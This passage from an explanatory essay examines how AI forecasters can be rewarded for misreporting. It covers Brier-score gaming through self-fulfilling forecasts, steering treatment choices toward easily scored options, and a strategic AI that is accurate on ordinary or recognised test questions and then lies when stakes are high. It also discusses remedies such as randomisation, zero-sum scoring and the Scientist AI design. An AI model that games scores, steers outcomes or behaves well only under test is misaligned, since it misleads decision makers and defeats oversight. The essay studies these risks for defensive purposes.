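| 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 | infinite |

The AI scores better by announcing a false probability, which also changes how many shortages there are. In Murphy's decomposition, announcing 0% every time adds 0.04 of calibration error but removes 0.08 of uncertainty, because events with a 20% chance are easier to predict than events with a 40% chance. The log score rules out announcing 0%, but the AI still scores best by announcing about 18%, which results in an actual chance of 29%.

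The lie prevents shortages in this example only by luck, because the Brier score rewards the AI for bringing about whichever outcome it can make more predictable. If the chance of a shortage were $0.3+0.5p$ instead, the self-consistent report would be 60%, but the AI would get its best score by reporting 100%, which would raise the chance of a shortage to 80%.

### How far the best-scoring report can be from the truth

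Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are situations where exactly one report is self-consistent but some other report scores better. If the public's reaction is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent.

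They also limit the damage. Let $L$ be the most that the event's probability can move for each unit of change in the announced probability (0.5 in the shortage example). With two outcomes and the Brier score, the best-scoring report satisfies

$$|p-f(p)|\le L\,\left|p-\tfrac12\right|.$$

With $L=0.5$ the report can be wrong by at most 25 percentage points, and in the shortage example it is wrong by 20. A forecaster with little influence therefore has little reason to lie. But the health service needs forecasts near zero to be very precise. The bound guarantees that a very low forecast is within a tenth of a percentage point of the truth only if $L$ is about 0.002 or less.

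For questions with two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the best report as close to honest as anyone likes. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules whose penalties grow exponentially along the probability scale. In the shortage example, a rule that guarantees an error of at most one percentage point when $L=0.5$ would make 42% the AI's best announcement, and the chance would then be 41%. But that rule penalizes a small error near 67% about 4,000 times as heavily as the same error near 50%, so a model trained on it might hardly learn to tell 45% from 55%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect.

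With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do it. Some error always remains possible, and for small $L$ that error is at least proportional to $L$. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes under the Brier score. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10 on average.

Changing how the AI learns works better than changing the rule. If developers announce a forecast, see how often the event then happens, and retrain the AI to match that frequency, the training doesn't reward the AI for the effect of its next announcement. Starting from 0% in the shortage example, the forecasts would rise to 20%, 30%, 35% and 37.5%, and settle at 40%.

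### When several honest answers exist

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. Because depositors read the forecast and react to it, three answers are self-consistent: 10%, 60% and 90%. If the AI forecasts 10%, most depositors stay calm and the chance is 10%, but if it forecasts 90%, they panic and the chance is 90%.

A calibration test can't detect a forecaster that exploits this. Suppose an AI covers many such banks and gives half of them a 10% chance of failing and the rest a 90% chance. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.09, far better than the 0.25 it would get by forecasting the base rate for every bank. But it can discriminate between the banks only because it decided which ones would probably fail.

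Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that influence is not a fault, since people consult a forecaster in order to be influenced by the answer. The danger is that a capable system could learn to choose between self-consistent answers to serve its own ends. He proposes that the AI report a range fixed by a rule set in advance. Under a mild assumption about how people react, the range runs from the probability if the AI said nothing to the probability at which repeated announcements would settle. If the bank's chance of a run were 30% with no announcement and settled at 10% after repeated ones, the AI would say 10–30%. The AI then has no choice of answer, but the answer is vaguer. Proper scoring rules are also hard to design for ranges, as Heitzig notes, so an AI that answered this way would have trouble building a track record.

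An older proposal is to ask how likely the event would be if nobody read the answer. Heitzig objects that the person asking will read the answer, so it describes a situation she knows she is not in. For the bank, the answer would be 30% whatever she and the other depositors did next.

Sometimes no forecast can be correct once people react to it. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) imagine officials who impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many COVID-19 cases is above 50%, and suppose that distancing always works. A high forecast then prevents the cases and a low one allows them, so every forecast is wrong. The forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting what will happen under each policy, which here means many cases without distancing and few with it. Announcing these predictions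 doesn't make them wrong, provided that the announcement affects cases only through the policy.

### Forecasts used to choose between actions

Decision makers usually want forecasts that depend on the action, but these forecasts bring back the incentive to lie. An example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), adapted here to medical treatments, shows why. Treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. The health service asks an AI to forecast the cure rate of each, gives patients the treatment with the higher forecast, and scores the AI on the result.

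If the AI is honest, the service chooses A, and the AI's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it says 20% for A and 25% for B, the service chooses B, and the loss falls to 0.19, but only half as many patients recover. The AI's record still looks excellent because the false forecast about A never resolves, so only the true forecast about B is scored.

The same gap affects the new treatment. If the AI had put the risk of disaster at 1%, the health service would have refused the treatment, and nobody would have learned whether 1% was right. Only forecasts below the 0.2% threshold get scored. An AI that wanted a good average score could call every drug it was unsure about dangerous, which would have the same effect as declining the hard questions.

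Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2011, which is to choose at random. Suppose the service gives A to 90% of patients and B to 10%, and multiplies each score by one over the probability of the choice, so that results from B count ten times as much as their raw score. If $\pi_a$ is the probability of choosing treatment $a$ and $S_a$ is the expected score on it, the AI expects

$$\sum_a \pi_a\cdot\frac{1}{\pi_a}\,S_a=\sum_a S_a.$$

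The probabilities cancel, so the AI gains nothing by influencing the choice, and it does best by being honest about both treatments.

But one patient in ten now gets the worse treatment, and the overall cure rate falls from 50% to 47.5%. Lowering B's share to 1% would give fewer patients the worse treatment, but each result from B would then count a hundred times, and a single patient could swing the AI's record. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) lists this high variance as a drawback, along with large worst-case losses for the decision maker. It suggests scoring forecasts of something observable that stands in for the consequences, so that the score no longer depends on the choice. Choosing at random is acceptable when doctors don't know which treatment is better, as in a clinical trial, but not when the AI predicts that a drug will probably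 kill people.

Boeken and colleagues offer two ways to avoid randomising. One is to reward the AI mainly for good results. If the service knows that the two cure rates differ by more than 10 percentage points, it can give the AI a reward of 1 for each cured patient plus 0.1 times an accuracy score between 0 and 1. If the accuracy score is one minus the Brier loss, the AI's expected reward is 0.575 if it is honest and 0.331 if it steers patients to B. The service must assign a numerical value to everything it cares about, and must know the size of the gap in cure rates before it asks the AI.

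Their other method removes the reward for choosing easy events. It subtracts an estimate of the unavoidable uncertainty, $q(1-q)$, from the Brier loss, which leaves only the squared error $(p-q)^2$. An honest forecast then has an expected loss of zero whichever treatment the service picks. To make the estimate, the service needs at least two outcomes for each option it might take, and in practice many more. That is possible for cure rates, since many patients take each treatment, but not for a one-off question such as whether a regulator will withdraw the drug. The method also only removes the AI's incentive to lie about the option not taken, without giving it an incentive to be right about that option.

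### Setting predictors against each other

In *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), two or more AIs answer the same questions. Each AI's reward is its own score minus the average of the others' scores, so the rewards always sum to zero. If a choice makes events easier to predict, it raises the other AIs' scores just as much, so an AI gains nothing by steering the decision maker toward that choice.

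Suppose two AIs both know the cure rates and are honest about B. The service goes by the more hopeful forecast for each treatment.

| First AI on A | Second AI on A | Service chooses | First AI's expected payoff | Second AI's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | A | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| 20% | 20% | B | 0 | 0 |

The two AIs can't settle on the last row, because either could gain 0.09 by going back to 50%. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a set of reports where no AI can gain by changing only its own) the service takes the best option and gets honest forecasts about it. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. So a developer is unlikely to arrive at the right incentives by accident.

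The proof assumes that all the AIs know the true probabilities. If they know different things, an AI can again gain by steering the choice. Suppose the first AI knows that B cures 25% of patients, the second thinks it cures 35%, and the service averages their forecasts. The first AI expects to gain 0.01 whenever the service picks B and nothing when it picks A. It can get B picked by forecasting 0% for A, which lowers the average for A to 25%, below the 30% average for B.

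Hudson's experiments in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes are encouraging on this point. Zero-sum training prevented manipulation even when he made some pairs of predictions differ by randomly switching off parts of the network. It also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. Without zero-sum training, models became more accurate about whichever action was chosen and less accurate about the other actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving.

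Those models learned to manipulate because Hudson deliberately let training reward them for their effect on the decision. Training on past events, as Turtel and colleagues did with news questions, gives no such reward, because a new forecast can't change an old outcome. Hudson lists other ways manipulation could arise. A model might search for the answer that will score best, or behave differently once it has influence it lacked in training. Developers or the market might also keep the systems with the best live scores, and some of those scores could come from steering outcomes.

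### An AI that is accurate until it matters

All of these remedies assume that the forecaster wants a good score. A strategic predictor might have other aims and forecast accurately in order to be trusted. It could forecast well on a thousand ordinary questions, then answer falsely when it recognised one where a false answer would advance its aims.

A track record is almost no help against this possibility. Suppose the health service thinks there is a 5% chance that the AI is strategic and a 95% chance that it is honest, and that both kinds would produce the record it has seen with the same probability $\ell$. By Bayes' rule,

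$$P(\text{strategic}\mid\text{record})=\frac{0.05\,\ell}{0.05\,\ell+0.95\,\ell}=5\%.$$

The length of the record affects only $\ell$, which cancels. After a million accurate forecasts the answer is still 5%.

A good record can even raise the chance that the AI is strategic. The health service might start with a 60% chance that the AI is honest and able, 5% that it is strategic and 35% that it is incompetent. A long accurate record rules out incompetence, so the chance that the AI is strategic rises to 5/65, or about 8%.

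A 5% doubt is too much for the treatment. If the health service uses the base rate for that 5%, as it did earlier for its other doubts about the record, the overall risk is about 0.26%, above the 0.2% threshold. The risk would be higher still if a strategic AI might recommend harmful drugs on purpose.

Only evidence that the two kinds of AI would produce at different rates can distinguish them. High-stakes questions would provide such evidence if their answers became known and the AI could not tell them from other questions. Suppose each such question had a 20% chance of exposing a strategic AI. If ten questions exposed nothing, the probability that the AI is strategic would fall from 5% to about 0.6%. But if the AI recognised nine in ten of the questions as tests and behaved well on those, it would take about 110 questions to get the same reassurance. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested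 AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Questions with real consequences are better tests than invented ones, but testers who use them have to accept the consequences of a false answer.

Evidence from inside the model could be more direct. If researchers could read the probability a network computed internally, they could compare it with the one in its output. The problem of reading this internal probability is known as eliciting latent knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is not fully solved.

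The health service can also ask how developers trained the AI, because the answer affects the 5% itself. A model trained to imitate people may pick up their goals along with their knowledge, and a model rewarded for pleasing its evaluators has learned to choose answers for their effects. A model trained in neither way deserves less suspicion, even before it has made any forecasts.

### The argument for Scientist AI

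Scientist AI is designed to justify that lower suspicion. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Bengio and colleagues want training to move the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for a broad prior and a fixed set of data.

A step called contextualisation records measurements, proofs and the results of computations in the data as facts, and nearly everything else as something somebody said. "The drug is safe" in a company's press release becomes "the company said on this date that the drug is safe", and the Predictor has to work out whether the claim is true as part of explaining why the company made it. This is meant to make the Predictor treat human goals and lies as evidence about people rather than as examples to copy.

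Training also never rewards the Predictor for what its answers bring about, a condition the designers call consequence-invariance. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, which is developing the design, gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the game to be right. A Predictor trained only on a fixed set of past data gets no reward for making its own predictions come true. It can still forecast the effects of its answers if asked.

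Ordinary software around the Predictor controls which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, it queries the Predictor for how much the release would raise the odds of a harm the designers specified, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. When there are several self-consistent answers, as with the bank, the software selects one using explicit rules that people can audit. Heitzig proposes his range as a way to avoid that choice.

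The training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers would raise the odds of the specified harm above a set limit even with the safeguard in place. They prove that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

To define these two quantities, they sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, so that those in one band fit the target about equally well. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one Predictor in a billion was dangerous in every band, and training could make them at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be no more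 than one in a million. (These numbers are invented.)

The proof is short, but the argument depends on the two quantities being small. Bengio and colleagues think $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because the harms they have in mind require many errors that fit together. In their example, the Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each. If 1% of Predictors would make any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. They think $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because nothing in the training points towards the dangerous Predictors, so training could favour them only through an accidental correlation.

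### Objections and replies

The figure of $10^{-20{,}000}$ depends entirely on assuming that errors are independent, but a network's errors often share a cause. If a single mistaken belief about vulnerable people led to all 10,000 bad judgements, the figure could be nearer 1%. Bengio and colleagues describe the calculation as a heuristic, and their theorem does not assume independence. They also accept that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors lie in directions where a network can vary widely with little change in its loss. Testers could refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

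Another objection is that a capable predictor might develop aims that nobody rewarded. The reply is that a hidden aim would have to produce the same pattern of coordinated errors, which is rare within each band and not favoured by training. This reply is reasonable if the sparsity claim is true, but it adds no support for that claim.

On latent knowledge, Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor can be made to state the reasons behind a forecast in plain language and give each a probability. It calculates the forecast from those probabilities, so the stated reasons must affect the result. They concede that a network might have beliefs it can't put into words.

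*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises doubts about AI oracles in general and names Scientist AI as a prominent example. It cites a 2012 argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating an oracle offers little safety if its aims are already bad. Bengio and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they hope to train a system that never acquires aims, rather than contain one that has them. The paper also objects that an oracle has to know to help a defender more than an attacker, which assumes some success at giving AI the right values. In Scientist AI, that task falls to the people who specify the harms. Bengio and colleagues admit that writing a definition of harm that withstands determined optimisation might amount to solving the alignment problem, but argue that theirs need not be perfect because training never optimises against it.

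The bound does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, a poor prior, or data selected to steer the result. Nor does it cover misuse of an honest Predictor, agents built on top of one, or interactions between several Predictors. It also assumes that the safeguard would be adequate if the Predictor matched its target exactly. The paper sets out requirements for a system, including for contextualisation, but does not supply a finished method, so no Predictor of this kind has a track record to examine.

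The argument may not apply to the treatment, because one false answer about one drug could be enough to do the harm. If it did apply, it could help in a way that no track record can. Suppose the health service were 80% sure that the argument was sound, and put the chance of a strategic AI at 5% only if it was not. The overall chance of a strategic AI would fall to about 1%, and the overall risk from the treatment would fall to 0.13%, which is below the threshold.

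Consequence-invariance, however, creates a problem for anyone who relies on track records, because it forbids developers to choose between versions of the Predictor by their errors after deployment. Doing so would favour a version that made its own forecasts come true. A health service that buys whichever AI has the best live record puts the same selection pressure on the whole market. It could reduce that pressure by comparing systems only on forecasts that stayed sealed until the questions resolved, since a forecast nobody has read can't affect the outcome.
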